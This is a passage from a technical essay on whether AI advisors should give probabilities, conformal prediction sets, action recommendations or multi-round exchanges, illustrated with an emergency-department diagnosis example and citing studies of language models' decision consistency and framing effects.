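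The guarantee is for marginal coverage, which is an average over all patients. A doctor would prefer 95% coverage for patients like the one she is treating, and may assume the label means this. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that no useful method can provide this without assumptions about the data. For a numerical outcome such as blood pressure, any method with 95% coverage for every combination of features must give intervals of infinite expected length when the data are continuous. If no two patients have exactly the same measurements, the records contain nobody identical to the new patient. Nothing in them rules out a very different outcome for patients identical to her, so the set has to include every possible outcome.

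Guarantees are possible for broader groups of patients, such as age bands. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) shows that the ordinary threshold is the solution to a regression with only a constant. Adding terms for the groups lets the threshold vary between them.

Developers can also set a separate threshold for each outcome. In this department, only 79% of patients with a clot currently get a set that includes it. To raise this to 95%, the advisor has to list a clot whenever it gives one at least a 4% chance. The patient with the 70/26/4 forecast then gets all three illnesses, while a patient with a 70/30/0 forecast still gets {viral, bacterial}. A doctor who follows the worst-case rule admits the first and gives antibiotics to the second. Her average loss falls from 24.7 to 19.9, the same as with the full probabilities. This requires more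 data, since the threshold for clots needs at least 19 held-out patients who had one, or about 250 patients altogether.

### A bound that holds 95% of the time

A doctor who best responds to a forecast minimises her average loss. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani and colleagues consider a user with a different aim, who wants a limit that the loss will rarely exceed. Write a(X) for the action the user takes in case X, and b(X) for the limit that comes with it. The user requires that

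Pr[ℓ(a(X), Y) ≤ b(X)] ≥ 1 − α,

and wants the average of b(X) to be as small as possible. In finance, a limit of this kind is called value at risk.

For the patient with the 70/26/4 forecast and α = 0.05, antibiotics have a limit of 10, because the illness has a 96% chance of being an infection, in which case the loss is at most 10. The limit for sending the patient home is 30. Admission also has a limit of 30, which is its loss in the 70% of cases where the infection is viral. This user should therefore prescribe antibiotics. The worst-case rule gives the same action and limit using only the set {viral, bacterial}.

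Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, gives short proofs of why this holds. When the set contains the true outcome, an action's loss can't exceed its largest loss over the set. The set contains the true outcome at least 95% of the time, so this limit holds at least that often.

The other proof shows that a suitable prediction set leads to an action with the lowest possible limit on loss. It starts with an action that has this limit and collects all the outcomes for which the action's loss stays within it. These outcomes have a total probability of at least 95%, so they form a valid prediction set. No other action can have a smaller worst loss over this set, because its limit would then be lower than the lowest possible. Applying the worst-case rule to this set therefore gives an action with the same limit.

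Simeone's proofs cover a single case in which the advisor knows the true probabilities. Kiyani and colleagues extend them to marginal coverage, where the 95% applies only on average. They prove that if users know only the sets and their coverage, and α is below one half, the worst-case rule gives the best limit they can be sure of. Their equivalence theorem shows that applying the worst-case rule to well-designed sets can achieve an average limit as low as the lowest attainable by someone who knows the full distribution.

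This does not conflict with Blackwell's theorem, because the sets are designed for one user with one table of losses.

### Risk-Averse Calibration

An ordinary set contains the likeliest outcomes. The best set for a user who wants a low limit may leave out a likely outcome if its loss is large, and its coverage may be higher for some patients than for others, as long as the average is 95%. Kiyani and colleagues build such sets with an algorithm called Risk-Averse Calibration:

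1. For each case and each possible level of coverage, use the model's probabilities to find the action with the lowest limit. The set contains the outcomes for which that action's loss is within the limit.
2. Put a price on missing the true outcome. Reduce the coverage for a case only if this lowers the limit by more than the added chance of a miss multiplied by the price.
3. Find the lowest price at which coverage on the held-out cases, with the new case counted among them, is still at least 1 − α. The new case's outcome is unknown, so repeat the search for each possible outcome and keep those that fall inside their own set.

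The last step ensures the coverage by the same exchangeability argument as before, even if the model's probabilities are wrong. Better probabilities lower the limits.

Suppose the penalty for a miss is 100 points. For the 70/26/4 patient, leaving the clot out of the set lowers the limit from 30 to 10 and adds a 4% chance of a miss, which is an expected penalty of 4 points, so it is worth leaving out. For the 50/20/30 patient, leaving it out would also lower the limit by 20 points but would add an expected penalty of 30, so the clot stays in. This gives the same sets as before, with an average limit of 14.

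If the hospital accepts 92% coverage, the penalty for leaving out the true illness can fall to 60. Leaving out the clot for the 50/20/30 patient then adds a penalty of only 18 points, so no set includes the clot and every patient gets antibiotics. The average limit on loss falls to 10 and holds for 92.4% of patients. But the other 7.6% are all the patients with a clot, and the average loss rises from 24.7 to 68.7. An ordinary 92% set for the 50/20/30 patient would have left out the bacterial infection, which is the least likely illness. Risk-Averse Calibration keeps the infection and leaves out the likelier clot because the clot can cause such a large loss.

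Kiyani and colleagues tested Risk-Averse Calibration on chest X-rays from patients who were healthy or had pneumonia, COVID-19 or another lung opacity. The possible actions were to do nothing, give antibiotics, quarantine the patient or order more tests. The algorithm gave better guarantees than three other kinds of set at every value of α. Choosing the action with the highest expected utility under a calibrated forecast gave the highest average utility, but it left more than 60% of COVID-19 patients without any action. Risk-Averse Calibration reduced this to under 10% at α = 0.02, while average utility fell by less than 5%. In a test on film recommendations with α = 0.05, it recommended 75% fewer films that the user rated 1 or 2 out of 5, while average utility fell by 15%.

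These results show that the algorithm limits bad outcomes as intended, but they are weaker evidence against forecasts. In the X-ray experiment's utility table, doing nothing for a COVID-19 patient loses 10 points and quarantining a healthy person loses 8. Anyone who thinks a missed case is much worse than a needless quarantine would need a different table, which would also change the best response.

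Another weakness is that the guarantee is an average over actions. If surgeons operate on 5 patients in every 100, all five operations could exceed their limits without breaking a 95% guarantee. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, therefore require the limit to hold 95% of the time among the patients who receive each action. This resembles decision calibration but is harder to achieve, because adjusting the sets changes which patients receive which action. Part of the equivalence theorem also no longer holds. The best sets still lead to a valid rule, but a rule that doesn't use sets may do better. In experiments on two datasets, the method had far fewer misses within each action group than earlier methods, and its utility was competitive.

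All of this assumes that the action does not affect the outcome. For cases where it does, as when radiotherapy affects survival, *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the worst-case rule by giving each action its own set of likely outcomes. The user then compares the worst outcome in each set. Building these sets requires the same causal knowledge as forecasting each action's effects.

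### Disasters outside the set

The worst-case rule limits the loss 95% of the time but allows any loss in the other 5%. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (Wang and Dobriban, 2026) argues that the rule therefore gives users no reason to protect themselves against a rare disaster. The paper keeps the prediction set but returns to the usual aim of a low expected loss.

Suppose the user knows only that the true outcome is in the set with probability at least 1 − α. For a given action, write ℓ_in for the largest loss over outcomes inside the set and ℓ_out for the largest loss outside it. The expected loss is highest when all the probability inside the set is on its worst outcome and all the probability outside is on the worst outcome there. If ℓ_out is larger than ℓ_in, the worst case puts as much probability outside as the guarantee allows, which is α. The expected loss is then

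(1 − α) ℓ_in + α ℓ_out = ℓ_in + α(ℓ_out − ℓ_in).

If ℓ_out is no larger than ℓ_in, the worst case puts all the probability inside the set, and the expected loss is ℓ_in. So in general, the worst-case expected loss is the worst loss inside the set, plus α times any amount by which the worst loss outside exceeds it. Wang and Dobriban prove that choosing the action with the smallest total gives the best protection available if the set has 95% coverage for every kind of case.

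For the patient with the set {viral, bacterial} and α = 0.05, the correction changes the decision:

| Action | Worst loss inside | Worst loss outside | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 30 | 1000 | 30 + 0.05 × 970 = 78.5 |
| Antibiotics | 10 | 800 | 10 + 0.05 × 790 = 49.5 |
| Admit | 30 | 20 | 30 |

The worst-case rule picks antibiotics, and the corrected rule picks admission, which is also the best response to the full forecast.

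However, the corrected rule can be too cautious. Patients with the 70/30/0 forecast get the same set, so the rule admits them as well, although none of them has a clot. It therefore admits everyone in the department, for an average loss of 27.9, the same as with no advice. The worst-case rule has a lower average loss, 24.7, because only 2% of the patients with this set have a clot, well below the 5% that the guarantee allows. If the losses from a missed clot were twice as large, the worst-case rule's average loss would rise to 37.5, while the corrected rule's would stay at 27.9.

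The doctor could avoid both errors if she knew the coverage for each patient. The set {viral, bacterial} covers every possibility for the 70/30/0 patients, so their penalty would be zero and they would get antibiotics. The 70/26/4 patients would still be better off admitted, and the average loss would be 19.9. In Wang and Dobriban's theory, each case's ideal set has its own coverage level. Their practical algorithm, Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction, uses the model's probabilities to estimate those levels when it builds the sets, but applies the overall α when it chooses the action. An advisor that could report reliable coverage for each case would have most of what it needs to report probabilities.

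Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray experiment with their algorithm. With the original losses, it made fewer critical mistakes than Risk-Averse Calibration but had a slightly higher average loss. When they multiplied the losses from severe mistakes by ten, the losses under Risk-Averse Calibration rose sharply as α increased, while those under the new algorithm remained stable. The new algorithm also almost eliminated critical mistakes, and its average loss was close to that of best responding to a calibrated forecast. In a simplified driving task built from road photographs, it matched or beat every alternative on average loss. The size of the improvement depends on how bad the outcomes outside the set can be, as the formula implies.

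### Deciding from a set

Both rules are designed for a user who knows the coverage and nothing else about the probabilities. Hullman and colleagues argue that an ordinary user who wants a low expected loss can't fully determine the best way to use a set, because the set doesn't rank its members. The strategies they list draw on interviews and earlier experiments.

Some people use a set to verify their own judgement. In one image-labelling study, participants described choosing a label first and then checking whether the set contained it. Hullman and colleagues model this with a user who starts with her own probability p(y) for each outcome. She divides 1 − α among the members of the set, in proportion to her own probabilities, and divides α among the other outcomes in the same way. For a member y of the set C, her new probability is

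(1 − α) · p(y) / Σ_{y′ in C} p(y′).

A doctor who starts from the department's overall rates and sees {viral, bacterial} estimates the chances as 67.9% viral, 27.1% bacterial and 5% clot, so she admits the patient. She wrongly assumes that every set omits the true diagnosis 5% of the time. In this department, {viral, bacterial} omits it 2% of the time and the full set never does.

Others use the set to narrow down what they consider. Some participants in the same study read the set before looking closely at the image. Clinicians in another study said they would use sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital. Narrowing the options can save a lot of effort when the set contains four of a thousand possible labels. But a doctor who sees {viral, bacterial} may stop looking for a clot, as did the doctor in the opening example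 who sent the patient home.

The other two strategies are to treat every illness in the set as equally likely and to apply the worst-case rule. Both lead to antibiotics, as in the opening example. The table compares doctors who follow each of the four strategies with a perfect user. All five doctors admit the patients whose set contains all three illnesses.

| Strategy | Chance of a clot she assumes, given {viral, bacterial} | Action for that set | Average loss in the department |
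|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect use of the set | 2% | Antibiotics | 24.7 |
| Verify | 5% | Admit | 27.9 |
| Constrain | 0% | Send home | 27.9 |
| Spread belief evenly | 0% | Antibiotics | 24.7 |
| Guard against the worst | None needed | Antibiotics | 24.7 |

The average loss without advice is also 27.9, so the doctors who verify and constrain gain nothing from the set. The last two doctors match the perfect user only by luck. They ignore the clot whenever it is outside the set, so if missing a clot caused twice the loss, their average loss would be 37.5 and they would be better off without the set. Hullman and colleagues point out that only perfect use is certain to be at least as good as having no advice. They add that a user who fully understood how a patient's features relate to the illness would learn nothing from a set. Sets are therefore for people with partial knowledge, whose behaviour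 is the hardest to predict.

The same lack of structure may have practical benefits. In her blog post, Hullman suggests that a set could remind a hurried doctor of a condition she had overlooked, and that its size indicates how uncertain the model is. A display that always shows the model's top three diagnoses cannot indicate uncertainty by its size. Recht replies that when doctors can correct a bad decision later, a single prediction followed by further action is nearly optimal, so the quality of the set hardly matters. Hullman does not accept this in general, because the doctor still has to decide something at each point and the alternatives shown may affect the doctor's reasoning. A doctor who sends home a patient with a clot may not get a chance to correct that decision. Trials are needed to determine whether sets improve people's decisions in practice.

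### Sets tailored to one user

Ordinary conformal sets do not depend on anyone's losses. Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction*, call this generality a key feature, because developers can add the sets to any model without knowing how people will use them. By Simeone's argument from coverage, any user can apply the worst-case rule to the same set with their own losses and get a valid limit. The radiology manager, for example, holds no scanner slot when the set is {viral, bacterial}, with a limit of 0, and holds one when the set includes the clot, with a limit of 10. Her limits and the doctor's both hold at least 95% of the time.

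But a valid limit may be much higher than necessary, and lowering it requires considering the decision. To do this, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues penalise sets that are hard to act on. A doctor might prefer a set of diseases from the same family. Their methods keep the coverage guarantee and often find sets with much lower penalties than standard ones. Risk-Averse Calibration goes further and builds each set using one user's table of losses.

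Tailoring a set more closely to one user may make it less informative for another. If the hospital accepts 92% coverage, Risk-Averse Calibration gives every patient the set {viral, bacterial}. This is optimal for a doctor who wants the lowest average limit, but it gives the radiology manager no information, and her average loss is 7.6. Ordinary 92% sets would still list the clot for the patients who have a 30% chance of one, and her average loss would be 3.6. Decision calibration lets one forecast serve many users who minimise expected loss. Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether one family of sets can do the same for users who want a limit.

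Tailoring a set also requires the user's possible actions and losses, the same information the advisor needs to recommend an action. Risk-Averse Calibration first finds the best action for each level of coverage and then builds the set from that action, so it could report just the action and the limit on its loss. The set adds a list of the outcomes for which the limit holds. A doctor who suspects a clot can then see that clots are not on the list, so the limit of 10 on the loss from giving antibiotics does not apply if she is right.

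## The case for recommending an action

To build a tailored prediction set, an advisor needs the user's possible actions and losses. It can use the same information to recommend the best action instead, which leaves the user nothing to compute. Finding the best action from a forecast takes one multiplication for every combination of action and outcome, which is nine for the patient with the 70/26/4 forecast and 500 for a choice among ten treatments with fifty possible diagnoses. Software does these calculations instantly, and it doesn't round a 4% chance down to zero, as a hurried doctor might.

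A recommendation can also be correct despite errors in the forecast. "Admit" is right whenever the chance of a clot is above 2.5%, so a model that reports 4% when the true chance is 10% still gives this patient the right advice. A doctor who shares the advisor's losses and has no information the advisor lacks does as well with recommendations as with probabilities.

### When recommendations lose nothing

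Economists have a general version of this last point. In the theory of Bayesian persuasion, a sender knows the truth and commits in advance to a rule for turning it into messages. The receiver knows the rule, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and picks the action she expects to be best for her. By the revelation principle, the sender can achieve as much by recommending actions that the receiver will follow as by sending any other messages. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, trace the argument to a 2011 paper by Kamenica and Gentzkow.

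An advisor can take any set of messages, group them by the action the user takes in response, and replace each group with a single message recommending that action. The user's belief on seeing the recommendation is a weighted average of the beliefs she would have had under the messages it replaced, so each action's expected loss is the same weighted average of its expected losses under those messages. The recommended action was best under every one of them, so it is still best under the recommendation. She therefore follows the recommendation and does what she would have done before in every case.

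In the emergency department, the doctor admits both patients with a 4% chance of a clot and patients with a 30% chance. If the advisor replaces both forecasts with "admit", she knows only that their average chance is 12.7%. Her expected loss is 27.5 for admission, 108.9 for antibiotics and 133.9 for sending the patient home, so she still admits them all.

The principle protects the sender, who may not be acting in the user's interests. Yang and Zhang give the example of a buyer who gains 1 point from a good apple and loses 1 from a bad one, when only a third of the apples are good. If the seller is truthful about each apple, the buyer takes only the good ones and gains an average of 0.33 points per apple offered. If the seller instead recommends every good apple and 49.9% of the bad ones, a recommended apple is only slightly more likely to be good than bad, so she buys two thirds of the apples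 and gains almost nothing. Following the recommendations is still her best response, because they are the only information she has.

### Users who make mistakes

The proof holds only if the user always picks the best response. Yang and Zhang study a user who may pick any action whose expected loss is less than a tolerance δ above the lowest. The sender doesn't know which of these actions the user will pick, so it guards against the worst.

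Their counterexample has two actions and three states of the world. In a medical version with invented numbers, 49% of patients have disease A, 49% have disease B and 2% have a rare disease that neither available drug treats.

| Disease | Share of patients | Loss with drug A | Loss with drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0 | 1 |
| B | 49% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare | 2% | 1 | 1 |

The advisor knows each patient's disease and has the same losses as the doctor, whose tolerance is 1. If the advisor names the disease, the doctor is certain of it. For a patient with disease A, drug B is 1 point worse than drug A, so she rejects drug B. She makes the right choice whenever there is one, and the average loss is 0.02.

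If the advisor can only recommend a drug, patients with the rare disease must get one of the two recommendations. Suppose they get "drug A". That recommendation then covers 51 patients in every 100, of whom 49 have disease A. The expected loss is 0.04 for drug A and 1 for drug B. The gap of 0.96 is within the doctor's tolerance, so in the worst case she gives drug B to all 51. The average loss rises to 0.51, and no other way of dividing the patients between the two recommendations does better. In utilities, the advisor gets 0.49 instead of 0.98. Yang and Zhang state in Proposition 3.1 that, as the rare disease becomes rarer, recommendations lose at least half of the utility the advisor could achieve.

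The failure occurs here even though the advisor and the doctor want the same thing, but shared aims do limit the damage. The doctor's choice is never more than δ worse for her than her best response, and when the advisor has the same losses, the same limit applies to the advisor. In this example δ covers the entire range of possible losses, so the limit gives no protection. A doctor with a tolerance of 0.9 would follow both recommendations, and the average loss would be 0.02. The result is therefore a weak objection to recommendations from a well-meaning advisor to a reasonably careful user. It matters more when aims differ, because a small mistake by the user can then greatly harm the advisor. If the apple buyer thinks that 32% of apples are good, when the true figure is 33.3%, she ignores the seller's recommendations and buys nothing.

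Yang and Zhang also find that the advisor need only tell such a user which action is best and which others are within her tolerance. With three actions, that allows up to twelve different messages.

Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, reach a similar conclusion about a user who chooses noisily between two actions. If one action has an expected loss g points higher than the other, she picks it with probability

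1 / (1 + exp(βg)),

where a higher β means a steadier user. They find that the best recommendations can do worse than the best messages by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of states. When the sender cares only about the user's action, the best scheme still has a single message in favour of that action, but it reveals the exact state whenever it doesn't send that message. However, their sender never prefers the other action, whatever the truth. That describes an advertiser better than a medical advisor.

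When a noisy user shares the advisor's losses, a recommendation can be better or worse than the probabilities. Suppose the doctor should admit 60 of every 100 patients, and for those 60 she is choosing between admission and antibiotics. The table uses the formula above to show how much her mistakes add to the average loss.

| Doctor | Added loss with the probabilities | Added loss with "admit" |
|---|---|---|
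| Steadier (β = 0.05) | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Noisier (β = 0.02) | 4.4 | 13.4 |

When the steadier doctor sees the probabilities, she wrongly gives antibiotics to 35% of the patients with a 4% chance of a clot, because the two actions differ by only 12 points. If she sees only "admit", the actions differ by 81 points on average, so she nearly always admits. The noisier doctor disregards "admit" for 16% of patients. Some of them have a 30% chance of a clot, and each mistake with those patients adds 220 points.

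### Whose losses the advisor uses

A more common problem is that the advisor has the wrong losses. Suppose a patient with advanced cancer counts a missed clot at a fifth of the department's figure, which is 200 points if the doctor sends her home and 160 if she gets antibiotics. With the 70/26/4 forecast, the expected losses become:

- Send home: 0.26 × 30 + 0.04 × 200 = 15.8
- Antibiotics: 0.70 × 10 + 0.26 × 5 + 0.04 × 160 = 14.7
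- Admit: 28.3, as before

The advisor still recommends admission, which is now the worst of the three options for her, with a loss 13.6 points higher than that of antibiotics. The forecast is the same and may be perfectly calibrated. The mistake is entirely in the losses, so making the model more accurate would not correct it.

Knowing her own losses doesn't help the doctor if she sees only the recommendation. On her figures, admission is better than antibiotics when the chance of a clot is above 12.5%, compared with 2.5% on the department's. The 60 patients whom the advisor tells her to admit have a 12.7% chance on average, so even a perfect user with her losses would follow the advice. The average loss for these patients, on her figures, would be 27.5. With the probabilities it would be 18.5, because she would choose antibiotics for patients with a 4% chance of a clot and admission for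 those with a 30% chance.

An advisor can reduce this risk by asking about the user's losses or by inferring them from the user's replies over several rounds. It can also attach a condition to the recommendation. For this forecast, admission is best for anyone whose loss for a missed clot is more than five eighths of the department's figure, so the advisor can say "Admit, unless a missed clot matters much less to you than it does to us." Most patients can follow this advice without doing any arithmetic, and the others can see which judgement they may dispute. This works when a patient disagrees with one or two numbers in the table, but a patient who disagrees with half of them needs the probabilities.

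### Designing for the choices that change

The revelation principle assumes that the user follows every recommendation, but real users ignore some, often because they know something the advisor doesn't. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) treats a recommendation as an intervention whose value depends on the choices it causes.

McLaughlin and Spiess consider a user who chooses between two actions, such as hiring an applicant or not. The advisor can recommend either action or stay silent. In a given case, there are eight possible patterns for what the user would do after each recommendation and after silence. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a recommendation never pushes anyone away from the recommended action, which leaves four patterns. Two facts fully describe each one: the action A that she takes if the advisor is silent,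 and whether she complies with recommendations in this case.

A recommendation R therefore makes a difference only if she complies and R differs from A. Restated in losses, with ℓ(A) and ℓ(R) for the losses from the two actions, the average loss is

E[ℓ(A)] − E[(ℓ(A) − ℓ(R)) · 1{she complies and R differs from A}],

where the second term counts only cases in which the advisor sends a recommendation. The best recommendation for a kind of case is the one that helps the people whose treatment it changes. This can differ from the best action for all such cases. Suppose a test benefits most patients with a certain record, but doctors already order it for everyone who needs it. A recommendation to test can then change only the decisions about the remaining patients, who may be better off without it.

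McLaughlin and Spiess tested this with 1,083 people in an online hiring game. Each participant decided whether to hire each of 25 fictional applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All the engineering applicants were good hires, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Someone who made the best possible use of either the job or the personality type alone would decide correctly 76% of the time.

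The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four algorithms or to a control group without advice. The "predictive" algorithm made the best decision for each personality type. The "complementary" one was designed on the assumption that people would judge the engineers correctly by themselves, and it made the best decision for the other applicants. The two "triage" algorithms were versions of these that gave no advice on types B and C.

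| Algorithm | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
| Complementary | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Don't hire | 81.6% |
| Triage | Don't hire | Silent | Hire | Hire | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | Don't hire | Silent | Hire | Don't hire | 80.1% |

The predictive algorithm was the most accurate on its own, but the least helpful of the four. It recommended hiring type E applicants because of the engineers among them, whom participants would mostly have hired anyway. Participants needed help with the sales and communications applicants, and most of the type E applicants in those groups were bad. The complementary algorithm advised against hiring type E, and participants usually, and rightly, overruled it for engineers. They departed from its advice in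 26% of decisions and did better than they would have by always following it.

The results for withholding advice are less clear. A perfect user would have done best with complementary triage, making one mistake in 25. Real participants did about as well with the simpler complementary algorithm, and the difference was not statistically significant. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that people's own choices were noisy and that complicated advice was harder to use.

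The experiment is good evidence that the best decision-maker isn't always the best advisor, but no group saw probabilities, so it doesn't show that recommendations work better than forecasts. The conditions were also more favourable than in trials with clinicians. The designers knew exactly what participants knew, and everyone could consult a chart showing how job and personality determined quality. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received advice failed a question about how their algorithm worked, and among those 376 the differences between algorithms were mostly insignificant.

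An advisor's designers rarely know what users know, so McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the advisor learn from people's past mistakes. For each kind of case, it looks at decisions that people made without advice. An action passes the test if switching to it would have made the people who chose the other action better off on average. If neither action passes, the advisor recommends neither. If both pass, it recommends the one with the larger total gain. This rule has the best worst-case result if people are at least as likely to comply when they are wrong as when they are right, and if advice doesn't make their other decisions worse.

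The drawback of that protection is that the rule would not produce the successful complementary algorithm from the control group's decisions. It would make no recommendation for type A and recommend hiring everyone else, including type E. The designers would arrive at the complementary algorithm only if they assumed that people were about four or five times as likely to comply when they were wrong as when they were right. A hospital could find out how its doctors comply by randomly assigning different recommendation rules and measuring the outcomes, provided that doctors respond to each message in the same way whichever rule produced it.

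### Recommendations from language models

The advisor described so far is a program that combines a forecast with a written table of losses. A language model can recommend an action without either. Its advice may still match what a forecast and a consistent set of losses would imply, and several papers from 2026 test whether it does.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked four models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The paper uses two tests of consistency that do not assume any particular losses. First, if the stated probability contains everything the model used to judge the patient's condition, adding the decision to that probability should not improve predictions of the true diagnosis. Second, as the probability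 rises, the model should shift towards actions that are more valuable when the condition is present.

All four models failed the test of completeness on all four medical tasks. Using a model's decision along with its stated probability to predict the diagnosis reduced the error by 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout and by 5–6% for DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5, though for two of these three the average reduction could plausibly be zero. Decisions mostly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose, with one clear violation among the sixteen combinations of model and task.

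This weakens the argument, based on Blackwell's theorem, that probabilities are always at least as good as a recommendation. The theorem applies if the advisor computes the recommendation from the probabilities it reports. If a model's decision contains information about the patient that its stated probability leaves out, the decision is not a garbling of that probability, and a perfect user would want both.

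A companion paper by the same group, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), estimates the losses that best explain each model's decisions. For example, ordering treatment at a 10% risk implies a high loss for missing an illness. The table shows how often a model's decision was the best response to its stated probability under three sets of losses.

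| Model | Losses the model reports | Losses inferred from its decisions | Losses inferred when the prompt includes its stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

A user who asks one of these models what losses its advice is based on will therefore get an unreliable answer. The models tended to exaggerate how much more weight they gave to missed illnesses than to false alarms. The middle column may also make the models look better than they are, because some of them deferred on almost every case in some tasks, and a constant choice is easy to explain.

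Including the stated probability in the prompt made the models' decisions much more consistent, but the models also deferred less, as if they now assigned a greater loss to deferring. The probability should have affected only their forecasts, but it also changed the value judgements their decisions implied.

The researchers also told the models which losses to use. The implied losses usually moved towards the instructed ones, but often stopped short or overshot. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and more often still for DeepSeek-R1. This seriously weakens the claim that an advisor can do the user's arithmetic. When a loss table exists, it is safer to ask the model only for probabilities and do the calculations with ordinary software.

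Newer models do better. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases each in three areas: screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden identities called Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They described the same decision in three ways. They might tell a model to act if the probability was above 10%, that a missed case was nine times as bad as a false alarm, or that acting was a bet that would gain 9 points or lose 1. All three descriptions imply a 10% threshold, which is also the radiology manager's threshold for holding a scanner slot.

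The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, acted close to the instructed thresholds, and the description made little difference. Weaker models acted at different thresholds depending on the description, often requiring a higher probability when the action was a bet. For the best models, a single stated probability also predicted decisions over 90% as well as all their other answers combined. These results suggest that much of the inconsistency in earlier models came from limited capability. But all the decisions in the study depended on a yes-or-no fact, and most were a choice between two actions, which is simpler than choosing among treatments for several possible illnesses.

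The study also found that a model's forecast can depend on which reasoning it produces on a given attempt. Smolin and Wilder had two mid-range models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A patient near the threshold could therefore get different advice on a second attempt, and a recommendation alone doesn't show how close the decision was.

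### Gain and loss wording

A "60% chance of success" and a "40% chance of not succeeding" are the same forecast, so they should lead to the same advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models give the same advice for both wordings, using 240 invented decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. Each prompt gave a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success, worded as a gain or a loss, and the model had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

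The models' answers changed with the wording in 32.4% of comparisons. The rate ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, and was 33.4% for GPT-5. Only 0.63% of comparisons switched between yes and no. In the most common change, a model was uncertain when the prompt gave the chance of success and advised against the action when the prompt gave the chance of failure. So the wording mostly affected whether the user got a definite recommendation. This still matters to a user who treats "uncertain" as permission to go ahead.

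Random variation does not explain the effect. In a follow-up with three of the models, repeating a prompt with the same wording changed the answer 7.1% of the time, while switching between gain and loss wording changed it 34.3% of the time. The result does not contradict Smolin and Wilder's finding about GPT-5.6 Terra, which was not among the seven models. Smolin and Wilder's prompts also specified a threshold or a set of payoffs. Most of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios did not specify the losses, so the models had to supply their own, which gave the wording more room to influence them.

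Stating both the chance of success and the chance of failure in the prompt reduced the changes from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as the variation between repeated answers. Telling the model to work out the complementary probability and ignore the wording reduced them only to 22.8%. An advisor could add the missing probability automatically before passing the question to the model. This would make the advice more consistent, but because most of the scenarios had no agreed losses, the experiment could not show whether the consistent advice was right.

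## The case for several rounds of exchange

A doctor who receives a single recommendation cannot tell the advisor what she has noticed. If she receives a forecast instead, she can combine it with what she has noticed, but only if she can put a number on her observation. She may not need that number if she can reply to the advisor. Suppose the advisor recommends admitting a patient and she proposes antibiotics instead. The advisor can infer that she has seen something reassuring, revise its forecast and respond. On this view, designers should choose rules for a conversation, because no single message can draw on what both sides know.

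### Why honest Bayesians agree

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two honest Bayesians with the same prior beliefs cannot "agree to disagree". If their estimates are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains common knowledge as an endless chain in which Bob knows Alice's estimate, Alice knows that he knows it, and so on. Disagreement can't persist under these conditions because it is itself evidence. If the advisor says 4% and the doctor still says 0.4%, an advisor that trusts her reasoning has to conclude that she has information it lacks.

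Aumann's theorem leaves open how long two people must talk to reach that point. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson (2005) showed that they need to exchange on the order of 1/ε² bits to agree, with high probability, to within ε about a quantity between 0 and 1. This bound doesn't depend on how much either of them knows. Aaronson also gave an example in which the obvious method, repeatedly announcing one's current estimate, takes nearly as long as the bound allows.

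A doctor and a neural network are unlikely to share a prior. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) considers parties who start without a common prior. In the worst case, N parties need on the order of N²D messages to build one, where D is the size of the task, and Aaronson's bound applies only after that. Updating perfectly on everything said so far may also take more computation than either side can do.

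### Conversation calibration

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace perfect Bayesian reasoning with a form of calibration. In their protocol, the advisor and the user take turns forecasting the same case, starting with the advisor. They stop when two successive forecasts differ by less than a tolerance ε, then both learn the outcome.

Each side must satisfy conversation calibration. Take all the cases in which the conversation reaches round k, the speaker says v and the other party has just said v′. The outcome must occur in a fraction v of those cases. Write p_k for the forecast in round k, and Y for the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has a clot and 0 otherwise. For every v and v′,

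E[(Y − p_k) · 1{p_k = v and p_{k−1} = v′}] = 0,

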